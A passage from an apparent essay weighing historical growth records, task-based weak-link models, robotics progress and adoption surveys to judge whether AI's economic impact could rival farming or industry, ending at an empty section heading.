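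This evidence gives the doubters considerable support. Railways and steam engines changed the look of whole countries, yet the measurable gain from each was a few per cent of income or a fraction of a percentage point of growth. Citing the number of people who use AI as proof of its importance repeats the mistake that Fogel identified. But his method also shows that AI could be worth a great deal where nobody can do the job at a price people can afford, as with expert medical advice in a poor village or a research problem that has defeated every specialist. It is worth less where a competent person would do the same job for slightly more money, just as a railway was worth less beside a canal than where it competed with wagons. Nobody has yet added up how much of AI's use is of each kind.

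### What a steady growth rate can hide

A steady growth rate is weaker evidence than it seems that inventions such as electricity and computers had small effects. Growth of 2% a year for 150 years makes people about twenty times richer, and something had to produce that growth. Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept it from slowing. If growth had fallen to 1% without them, incomes would have risen only a little over fourfold, and Americans would now have less than a quarter of their actual income. A graph of actual growth would look equally flat whether the inventions prevented such a slowdown or had little effect.

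Jones applies the same thought to AI, which may be the latest idea that keeps growth at 2% for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic, but AI would still be enormously valuable. It would rank with electricity, and life would go on improving at about the speed people are used to. A doubter who denies only that AI will rank with farming or industry can accept all of this.

A more serious problem is that the American record starts in 1870, after the industrial revolution had already raised the growth rate, so it is a poor guide to whether anything will match that revolution. *Eureka all day long* (2025), an article from *The Economist*, puts growth in world output at about 0.1% a year over the seventeen centuries before 1700 and 0.5% a year from then until 1820. Growth reached 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and averaged 2.8% in the twentieth. An economist using the same method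 in 1700 could have observed that growth had stayed close to zero despite the watermill, the compass and the printing press, and wrongly predicted that it would remain there.

The doubters answer that no single technology raised growth in the industrial revolution either. Crafts concludes that an account of nineteenth-century British growth based mainly on steam is "surely misconceived". In a later article, Crafts argues that the essence of that revolution was "the 'invention of a new method of invention'", which sped up technical progress in the long run. On this reading, the growth rate rose because people got better at inventing in general, and any particular machine mattered much less.

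This supports the doubters only if AI is one more machine. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether it is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb added to growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo, which generates electricity, stands for general-purpose technologies, whose effects last longer because they lead to many other inventions. The microscope stands for tools that help people make discoveries. Crafts himself thought AI might bring a fourth industrial revolution because it could make research more productive. But microscopes, computers and other research tools also improved greatly during the 150 years of steady growth. To raise the growth rate, AI would have to help research far more than they did.

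Advanced AI might break the pattern of steady growth because it could take over thinking in general. Earlier machines took over particular mental tasks, as the calculator did with arithmetic, and people moved on to the tasks that remained. If AI could do those too, none of the earlier technologies it is compared with would be much like it. Jones, the economist who has set out the record of 2% growth most clearly, doesn't think that record settles the matter. He considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. In May 2026 he told Stanford alumni that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

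### Growth over twelve thousand years

People who expect AI to transform the economy often prefer a much longer record, in which growth has sped up. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used population estimates going back a million years to argue that the human population had tended to grow faster as it got larger. More people come up with more ideas, and better ideas about farming make it possible to feed still more people.

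If the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so any number of doublings fits within 2,000 years. More generally, if output *Y* grows at a rate of *sY*^*B*, with *s* and *B* both above zero, it becomes infinite after 1/(*BsY*₀^*B*) years, where *Y*₀ is its starting level. If *B* is zero, growth is steady and output never becomes infinite.

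David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied this idea to economic output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His data begin in 10,000 BCE, with output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and end in 2019, with about $74 trillion. He added random shocks to the equation to allow for events such as the Black Death, then fitted it to the data. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years.

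Roodman knows that output can't be infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could speed up dramatically or collapse, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of a new acceleration. To illustrate the instability, he imagines an economy with one unit each of workers, machinery, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to add a second unit of each. Twice the workers, machinery and skills produce twice the output, and better technology doubles it again, to four. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input grows by four units, from two to six. Three times the inputs and three times the technology multiply output by nine. Growth therefore speeds up from one generation to the next without any special breakthrough.

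Textbook models produce steady growth by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever the size or wealth of the economy. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats 2% growth as a law of nature, since Jones's graph shows the rate but not its cause.

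But the long record has serious weaknesses of its own. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, examines the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. One of his main objections is that the early figures are too poor to support it. Roodman's first figure is an estimated four million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard guess at the income needed to stay alive, and his next is for a date five thousand years later. Roodman himself quotes the compilers of a widely used set of ancient population figures, who half-jokingly admit that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

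With such data it is hard to tell a smooth acceleration from long periods of slow growth broken by a few jumps. Roodman's test favours jumps to some extent. When he fitted the model only to figures up to 1700, it gave about a 5% chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820. It also predicted too little growth for the rest of the nineteenth century, and too much since 1990. The possibility of jumps doesn't help the doubters much, since AI might cause the next one, but it removes the reason for expecting one around 2047. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a response to Garfinkel on Cold Takes, Karnofsky grants that the data are ambiguous but still thinks they fit accelerating growth reasonably well.

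Another objection is that the pattern has already stopped. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended the curve of world population and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children. More output no longer led to more people, which broke the loop Kremer had described.

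*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* shows how steady growth since about 1880 can be reconciled with the acceleration before it. In the models its author finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so steady income growth requires steady population growth. These models predict the steady growth rate seen since about 1880. They also predict acceleration if extra output produces extra people, as it did for most of history. Computers that could do the work of people would have a similar effect, since an economy can build more computers far more quickly than it can raise children. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* finds that standard growth models predict explosive growth if AI can replace human labour in this way.

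### How much the past can settle

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Jones's graph shows income per person, while Roodman's figures show total output. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so nearly all the growth in total output came from population growth. Total output can accelerate for thousands of years while the average person gets no richer. The same could happen with AI if most of the new output went into building and powering more AI.

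The 2% growth record is also weaker evidence than the long list of inventions suggests. Electricity, engines and computers spread through the same country during overlapping periods, and nobody can observe how it would have grown with only one of them, so the record is closer to a single case than to a dozen independent ones. It is still well measured, whereas the ancient figures are mostly population estimates.

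A comment on *Big tech transitions are slow (with implications for AI)* says that if the reference class is "integrating a new technology into the economy", AI should take decades. The essay itself uses a longer history, in which growth was hundredths of a per cent a year in the Stone Age, fractions of a per cent under farming and single figures under industry. Given that pattern, it says double figures in an age of AI don't seem crazy. But it still expects the change to take decades, because farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. So even the history that favours ranking AI with farming and industry gives little support for expecting a new economy within a few years.

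Which of the two records better predicts the size of AI's effect depends on whether AI remains a tool people use or can replace them in most work, including research. We can't tell from the past, because no earlier machine could replace people so widely. As long as people still do a large share of the work, 2% growth is the sensible default, and anyone who predicts much faster growth needs to explain why AI will raise the growth rate when electricity and a 100-million-fold gain in computing did not. If AI comes to do nearly all the work, the American record since 1870 will be less useful as a guide, because it comes from a different kind of economy.

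## Why the tasks AI cannot do may limit its effect

Economists argue that growth could stay near 2% a year even if AI takes over a large share of the work. Making almost anything involves many tasks, and speeding up some of them helps only a little while the others stay slow. Jones blames these slow tasks, which he calls weak links, for the modest effect of computers, and he thinks the large gains from AI will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Economists have put this argument into equations, which makes its assumptions easier to see.

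### Weak links

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets had become brittle in record cold, and once they leaked, the quality of the other parts made no difference. According to Conversable Economist, the accident partly inspired the O-ring theory of economic development, published in 1993 by Michael Kremer, the economist who linked population growth to new ideas. In that theory, the quality of each step multiplies the value of the product. If a firm does each of twenty steps with 99% reliability, 82% of its products work. If one step falls to 50%, only 41% work, and perfecting the other nineteen would raise that only to 50%.

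Jobs have weak links too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans. When software lowers the cost of reading scans, the rest of their work becomes more valuable, so automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise the wage. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a machine could take over their whole job.

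### What free work is worth

The equations need a number for how easily one task can replace another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma). If a task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, people use about σ% less of it relative to the other. When σ is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, and none can replace another. When σ is below 1, a scarce task limits how much the others can add to output.

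Jones and Tonetti combine the amounts of each task, *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on, into total output *Y* with a standard formula:

*Y*^*r* = *a*₁*Y*₁^*r* + *a*₂*Y*₂^*r* + …, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

The *a*'s are weights for the importance of each task. If σ is below 1, *r* is negative.

The simplest case is σ = 0.5, which makes *r* equal to −1. Suppose an economy has only two tasks, designing houses and building them, which matter equally and start at one unit each. Then 1/*Y* = 0.5 + 0.5, so output is 1. With ten times as many designs and the same amount of building, 1/*Y* = 0.05 + 0.5 and output is 1.82. With a million times as many designs, output is just under 2. More designs alone can't more than double output, because the houses still have to be built.

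The general result follows in three steps:

1. In a competitive market, each task's part of the sum equals its share of total cost. Tasks with a cost share of *s* therefore supply the fraction *s* of *Y*^*r*, and all the others supply 1 − *s*.
2. Now make the first group unlimited. Because *r* is negative, an infinite quantity raised to the power *r* is zero, so only (1 − *s*)*Y*^*r* is left.
3. Raising this to the power 1/*r* gives the new output, which is the old output multiplied by (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

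The table shows how many times larger output gets when a group of tasks becomes free and unlimited while the amount of every other task stays the same.

| Cost share of the free tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones has publicised two figures of this kind, and they rest on different elasticities. He told Stanford alumni in May 2026 that infinite software would make us "just 2% richer". Jones stated this as a rule, that unlimited amounts of a task raise output by that task's share of it. But the rule holds only for small shares and a σ of about 0.5. His published article, according to Conversable Economist, gives a gain of 19% if AI replaces all cognitive labour, which it counts as half of all inputs. That matches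 a σ of 0.2. With the 0.5 behind the software figure, replacing half of all inputs would double output, and with the 0.2 behind the cognitive figure, free software would add only 0.5%. (The March 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti has a similar-looking 18%, but for a third of output at σ = 0.3. The formula actually gives 19% there too.)

These calculations also leave out what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. Suppose half of all inputs were no longer needed for their current tasks and could do the remaining work equally well. The remaining tasks would then have twice the resources, and at σ = 0.2 output would rise by 138% instead of 19%. That figure is far too high for the short run, since a laid-off accountant can't rewire a house. Over a few decades people retrain, and young people choose different jobs, so the true gain is probably between the two.

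Even a 138% gain would be a one-time increase, equal to about 44 years of growth at 2% a year. The share of free tasks would have to keep rising for AI to match the industrial revolution.

### How low the elasticity is

Nobody has measured σ directly, but economists have measured something close to it, the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on σ because some of what looks like substitution is firms moving whole tasks from people to machines, which their model counts separately.

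Their other evidence is the share of American private-sector income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computers are now everywhere. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have responded to its collapsing price by buying enough more of it to raise that share.

This is good evidence about what happens when machines get better at tasks they already do. It is weaker evidence about what happens when they also keep taking on new tasks, as AI is doing, because that can raise machines' share of income.

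### Acemoglu's estimate for ten years

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu asked a more practical question than what free work would be worth. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates how much AI of the kind then on sale would cut costs within ten years. He multiplied three numbers:

- AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by what employers pay for them.
- Using it would be worthwhile within ten years for about 23% of those tasks, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
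- Where employers used it, labour costs would fall by 27%, or about 14.4% of the total cost of the task.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise of 0.66% in total factor productivity over the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowered this to 0.53%, because he expected later tasks to be harder for AI to learn than the early ones.

The cost-saving estimate is the most outdated. It averages two experiments in which people still did the job, writing short business documents or answering customers' questions with help from early chatbots. By May 2026 Jones could cite a model, Claude Opus 4.5, that did better than any human on a two-hour coding exam set by Anthropic, the company that makes it. The 23% figure is also doubtful. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for its own purpose, whereas a general-purpose model spreads the cost of development over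 millions of users.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If AI could affect half of all tasks, half of those were worth automating, and their total costs fell by half, the same multiplication would give a gain of 12.5% over ten years, or about 1.2 percentage points a year. These inputs are only illustrative, but Aghion and Bunel's figure of 0.7 points a year is already more than half that gain.

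Acemoglu's method is still a useful check on enthusiasm, because the economic effect of an impressive result on one task depends on all three numbers. He did not design it to cover AI that speeds up science, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. His estimate is therefore best read now as a forecast for the chatbots of 2023, and it is little help in judging whether AI will eventually rank with farming or industry.

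### What automation did after 1950

Jones and Tonetti look at a longer period. They measure how much automation has contributed to American growth, then project the same process into the future. Their model divides the economy into a fixed list of tasks. Within each task, people and machines are interchangeable, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and the March draft sets the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) at 0.3.

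To apply the model, they needed to know which tasks machines had taken over, and when. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33% of private-sector tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

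Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as a worker. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. A graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than a graduate was in 1950. Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

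They also estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. This supports the weak-links argument, since better machines doing the same tasks would soon have stopped helping much. But it also means that most productivity growth since 1950 has depended on machines taking over new tasks, which AI's supporters expect AI to speed up.

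All of this relies heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti describe the measurement as heroic, and in their January draft they called it the key "weak link" in their results.

### Two simulated futures

In the simulations, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. It raises growth, but the remaining human tasks limit how much.

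If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, the tasks it cannot do will limit growth for a long time. In the newest figures, which Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 2.3% by 2050, with income per person only 4% above its old trend. By 2075 growth is 2.6% and income is 15% above trend, and by 2100 the figures are about 3% and 38%. Jones and Tonetti's January draft had a faster rise, with income 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060.

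In the faster scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. The name refers to the long-running pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth starts at 4.7%, passes 7% by 2030 and reaches 13% by 2040. But the simulation begins in 2020, and American growth since then has averaged well below 4.7%. If the faster improvement began now, growth would presumably reach 7% and 13% several years later than the simulation shows.

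AI's effect in the very long run depends on whether people keep any tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest some that seem likely to stay human for decades, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or playing professional sport. If 5% of tasks always need people and the other 95% become free, output at σ = 0.3 rises to 3.6 times its old level. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%, which is 0.5% a year in the model. Nearly all income goes to the people who do those tasks, because everything else costs almost nothing.

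The result is different if machines eventually take over every task, because output then depends only on the amount of machinery, and machines can build more machinery. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the economy starts with 2.5 units of machinery for every unit of yearly output, invests 20% of output, and loses 5% of its machinery to wear each year. With these figures, if machines did all the work, the stock of machinery would grow by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If machines became twice as productive, the stock would grow by 11% a year, and if their productivity doubled again, by 27%. Growth would keep rising as long as machines kept improving.

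In reality, something else would probably prevent the explosion in the model, which includes only people and machines and leaves out land, fuel and minerals. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, so the explosion is best taken as showing that people would no longer be the limit.

If automation continues at its historical pace, income per person will follow nearly the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or always leave 3% of tasks to people. Growth statistics for the next few decades may therefore be of very little use in judging where AI will finally rank.

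### Slow growth now, fast growth later

The slow scenario also has an ending that seldom comes up when people quote it. In the version where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever quite reaching it, the outcome depends on how strongly growth feeds back into itself. Suppose each 1% of growth in total output eventually brings Φ% of growth in income per person, through research and automation. Total output grows at the rate of income per person, *g*, plus the rate of population, *n*. So

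*g* = Φ(*g* + *n*), which gives *g* = Φ*n*/(1 − Φ).

Jones and Tonetti calculate that Φ is 0.95 if automation follows its historical pattern. With population growing by 1% a year, income growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but it would rise so slowly that nobody now alive would see it reach that rate. Still, this supposedly cautious forecast ends with a far larger rise in growth than the industrial revolution brought to Britain.

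There are reasons not to take 19% literally. If population stopped growing, the same formula would give no long-run income growth, and birth rates are falling in most of the world. Φ is also so close to 1 that a small error in ChatGPT's estimates could put it above 1, and then growth would never settle at a steady rate. Φ is 2.06 in the computer industry.

Weak links are therefore a strong reason to expect AI's effects to be delayed, but they limit its eventual rank only if machines never take over some essential tasks. Jones seems to agree. He told the alumni that growth could explode, "but slowly", and that changes that take thirty years instead of five can still be very large.

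### Replacing workers instead of tasks

Critics of the model mostly accept its mathematics but question whether AI will take over tasks one at a time, as earlier machines did. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, remarks that nothing about the model is particularly "AI", since a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. The model's figures come from decades when no machine could learn a new job from instructions.

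Coey treats AI as a source of "digital workers", whose number grows as firms invest in computing. AI already seems to be turning into something like this in software engineering. Unlike a combine harvester, a digital worker can move to whatever task is holding up production. Adding digital workers also removes population growth as a limit in the formula for long-run growth. But they can relieve bottlenecks only in work that can be done on a computer. Jones and Tonetti count such work as about a third of output. At their elasticity, making all of it free would raise output by less than a fifth, not counting whatever the displaced workers go on to do.

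Coey also suggests that inventors will concentrate on the weak links. In the model, new ideas improve all machines in fixed proportions, regardless of what the economy needs most. Real companies pursue profit, and automating weak links is profitable because scarce work earns high pay. This is a reasonable criticism, but the incentive isn't new. For a century, high wages for electricians and nurses have given inventors a reason to automate their work, and the historical pace of automation already reflects that. For Coey's argument to work, AI must make such inventions easier as well as more profitable.

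AI might also help people with the tasks they still do. An electrician who can show a fault to an AI system and get an immediate diagnosis may finish more jobs in a day. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this kind of help because it assumes that either a person or a machine does each task alone. If AI makes people better at weak-link tasks, growth could be faster than the model's simulations suggest, even without full automation.

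Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building them into a model, and quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model".

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that computing power can eventually do all economically valuable work. In his model, growth depends on "bottleneck" work and can continue without more "supplementary" work. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottlenecks, and growth then follows the growth of computing. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

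Jones and Tonetti predict the opposite, that labour's share will rise towards 100% if people keep a few tasks. The predictions differ on whether the last human tasks are essential. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, so output would be zero without professional sport, just as it would be without electricity. That can't be right, and Restrepo's division of tasks into essential and inessential ones is more realistic. Care for people with dementia is a harder case, because families will probably pay almost anything for it. If they insist on human carers, care could come to dominate spending while the rest of the economy changes beyond recognition. Measured growth would then look slow, even though most people would say that a lot had changed.

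Restrepo's result still depends on his assumption that AI can do all valuable work, and it gives no reason to think that this will happen soon.

### How fast physical work is yielding

The boldest forecast, in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), is growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The post, a reply to a talk by Jones, accepts the model and a σ of 0.2, which it gives as the latest value, but argues that the elasticity hardly matters once people are no longer the weak links. It expects general-purpose robots to bring this about by around 2030 by doing physical work as well as a typical person.

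The post's evidence for the date comes largely from mental work. It cites a well-known graph by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) reports that in March 2025 the longest tasks a model could complete half the time were about an hour long. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. But these are mostly software tasks, and Bayesian Investor simply asserts that the pattern carries over to physical ones.

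Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, the idea that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Our ability to walk, see and handle things evolved over millions of years, but we did not evolve to play chess. AI's progress in mathematics and programming may therefore be a poor guide to its progress in physical work such as plumbing.

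The latest robots are better evidence. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The trial was a proof of concept on one kind of job. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a broader test, in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, although language models were not designed to control a body.

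By Kremer's arithmetic, a robot that succeeds 96% of the time at each step would get through twenty steps in a row only 44% of the time. Mistakes in packing car parts are easier to fix than mistakes in launching a shuttle, since a robot that drops a part can usually pick it up again. Mistakes in rewiring a building are harder to fix than dropped parts, because a fault behind a finished wall may go unnoticed until it starts a fire.

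Driverless cars show how long the last steps can take. Jones notes that more than twenty years have passed since cars drove themselves across a desert in a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Most cars still have human drivers. Supporters of the faster forecast can answer that those cars relied on software written only for driving, whereas today's robots use models that can apply what they learn in one job to another. Bayesian Investor thinks robots now mainly need ordinary hardware engineering, along with more computing power and data. That may be true, but even ordinary engineering takes time when it involves building millions of machines.

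At 30% growth a year, output would double about every two years and eight months. Power stations, mines and factories would have to keep up, or the economy would have to find ways to grow without them. The blog predicts that energy and similar limits will be the new weak links after 2030. This makes 30% growth harder to believe, because the elasticity matters again once something other than labour is scarce.

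### What the two sides disagree about

The elasticity, σ, matters most for the next few stages of automation. If AI takes over half of all inputs, the gain could be 19% if σ is 0.2 or 100% if it is 0.5, and published estimates of how easily machinery replaces labour don't rule out either value. When someone from Google DeepMind questioned the model after Jones's May talk, Jones apparently granted that he and Tonetti may have overstated the effect of weak links. But better estimates of σ would not settle his dispute with the Bayesian Investor blog, since both use 0.2.

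They disagree more deeply about which tasks will stay human, and whether growth depends on them. If only sport, live music and some kinds of care stay human, people could keep those jobs without slowing energy, medicine or manufacturing. If most building, repair and nursing do too, the economists' slow path is much more likely. The best robots of 2026 make that look less certain than it did when Jones and Tonetti wrote their March draft, though a proof of concept in a car factory doesn't yet show that robots can take over any of this work.

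The date is easier to test. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023, and machines were taking over fewer than 2% of those each year. For people's share to fall to 1% by 2035, machines would have to take over more than a quarter of the remaining tasks every year from now on. Even in the computer industry, the fastest they studied, the rate has been about 4%. Their figures end in 2023 at the latest, so they would not show any jump in the pace since then.

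## Why adoption may be slow, and what the data show so far

AI can take over work only after somebody has turned its abilities into a product, people have chosen to use that product, and employers have reorganised the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, however fast the technology improves. Their argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, so the advances of 2026 weaken it less than they weaken many other sceptical arguments. Researchers can also test its predictions about the next ten years against surveys and productivity figures.

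### Four stages between the laboratory and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species that will act on its own and decide its own future. They think people and institutions will decide what AI changes, and that this happens in stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the main things that slow it down.

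| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmark scores | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Product building | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps | Making a capable system reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use | Learning, and concerns about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

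It is easy to underestimate how far a capable model is from being a useful product. A language model can pass the bar exam, but, as Narayanan remarks, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. A model that made up one in fifty of the court cases it cited could pass the exam comfortably, but it could also ruin a law firm that relied on it. A legal product has to be right nearly every time, on whatever documents a client has.

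Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back invention. He thinks AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Driverless cars took decades partly because a company needs experience on real roads to make its cars safer, but can't put many cars on the road until they are safe. This limit should be much weaker where a computer can check the answer, as in a lot of programming, because a model can practise millions of times without any customers.

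*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates its thesis as a "long causal chain" between a rise in AI's abilities and its effect on society. It also clarifies that "normal" does not mean minor or predictable, as some readers had thought. Many of the limits along the chain lie outside the AI system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. To show how loosely ability and effect are connected, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecast of AI up to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. They found his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

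In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. But he expects future jobs to be radically different from today's.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim that strikes many readers as almost a tautology. That is fair for the stages themselves, since nobody can use a product before it exists, but knowing the stages doesn't establish how long each one takes. Someone who expects AI to pass through all four in five years could accept the whole table. The forecast of decades needs separate evidence, most of which comes from earlier technologies.

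### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Economists most often cite the electrification of American factories as an example of slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists could not explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took roughly another twenty years for them to supply half.

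A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long iron shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts had to turn even if only a few machines were in use, and long shafts wasted a lot of power through friction. Owners therefore packed their machines into compact buildings of several storeys and placed each machine where it could get power, even if that was a bad place for the work.

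The first factory owners to switch to electricity often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left the shafts, belts and building as they were. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. A factory could spread out over a single floor, in a lighter and cheaper building with daylight from the roof and room overhead for cranes. If one machine needed repairs, the others could keep running.

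An owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had little reason to scrap either, so most of these gains came only with new factories, which engineers and architects had to learn to design. The gains appeared in the 1920s, when total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. David found that the growth in electric motors could statistically account for about half of the increase.

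If AI follows this pattern, most firms that use it today are like the factories that replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the shafts. Suppose an insurer gives its clerks a chatbot but still passes every claim through the same five departments. The clerks write letters faster, but customers wait about as long as before. To gain much more, the insurer would have to redesign how it handles claims, which would mean changing jobs, software, and perhaps regulations.

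The comparison with electric motors has weaknesses. Factory buildings last for decades, whereas a company can change its software and office routines without replacing its buildings. Electricity also needed new wires and power stations before anyone could use it, but AI reached people through phones and computers they already owned. Both differences suggest that AI will spread faster than electric motors did, though we can't tell from them how much faster.

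### How many firms and workers use AI

The best regular figures on AI use by American firms come from the Census Bureau. It surveys a panel of 1.2 million businesses in rotation, 200,000 every two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

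In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and measured use jumped to about 18%, almost entirely because of the new question. On the new wording, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. Willison's chart shows use at about 41% among firms with 250 or more employees, and at 21% to 24% among those with fewer than fifty. Later figures may be harder to compare, because since mid-October the Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence", the name an executive order now requires for AI.

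Other sources report far more use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. But Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) explains that this figure, 55.9%, covers only businesses in the payment records of Ramp, a financial technology company. Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than the average business. In McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one function. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of whom worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

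The Census figure is the best guide to how many American businesses use AI, but it is a poor measure of how much they use it. A firm where one person asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a firm that has reorganized around AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

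Narayanan's slides use an estimate from the early years of chatbots, when about 40% of American adults used generative AI but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He converts this into a labour productivity gain of 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people got about a quarter more done while using it. Even the top of that range is less than incomes normally grow in half a year. The share of hours is probably higher now, and a much better tool should also save more time in each hour of use.

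These numbers allow a rough comparison with electric motors, which took twenty years to go from supplying 5% of factories' power to supplying half. The share of American businesses using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in just under eleven months. At that pace, half would use it by late 2029, about seven years after ChatGPT appeared. But the closest equivalent to motors' share of power is AI's share of working hours, and by that measure AI in its first years was about where motors were in 1899.

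### What firms have gained so far

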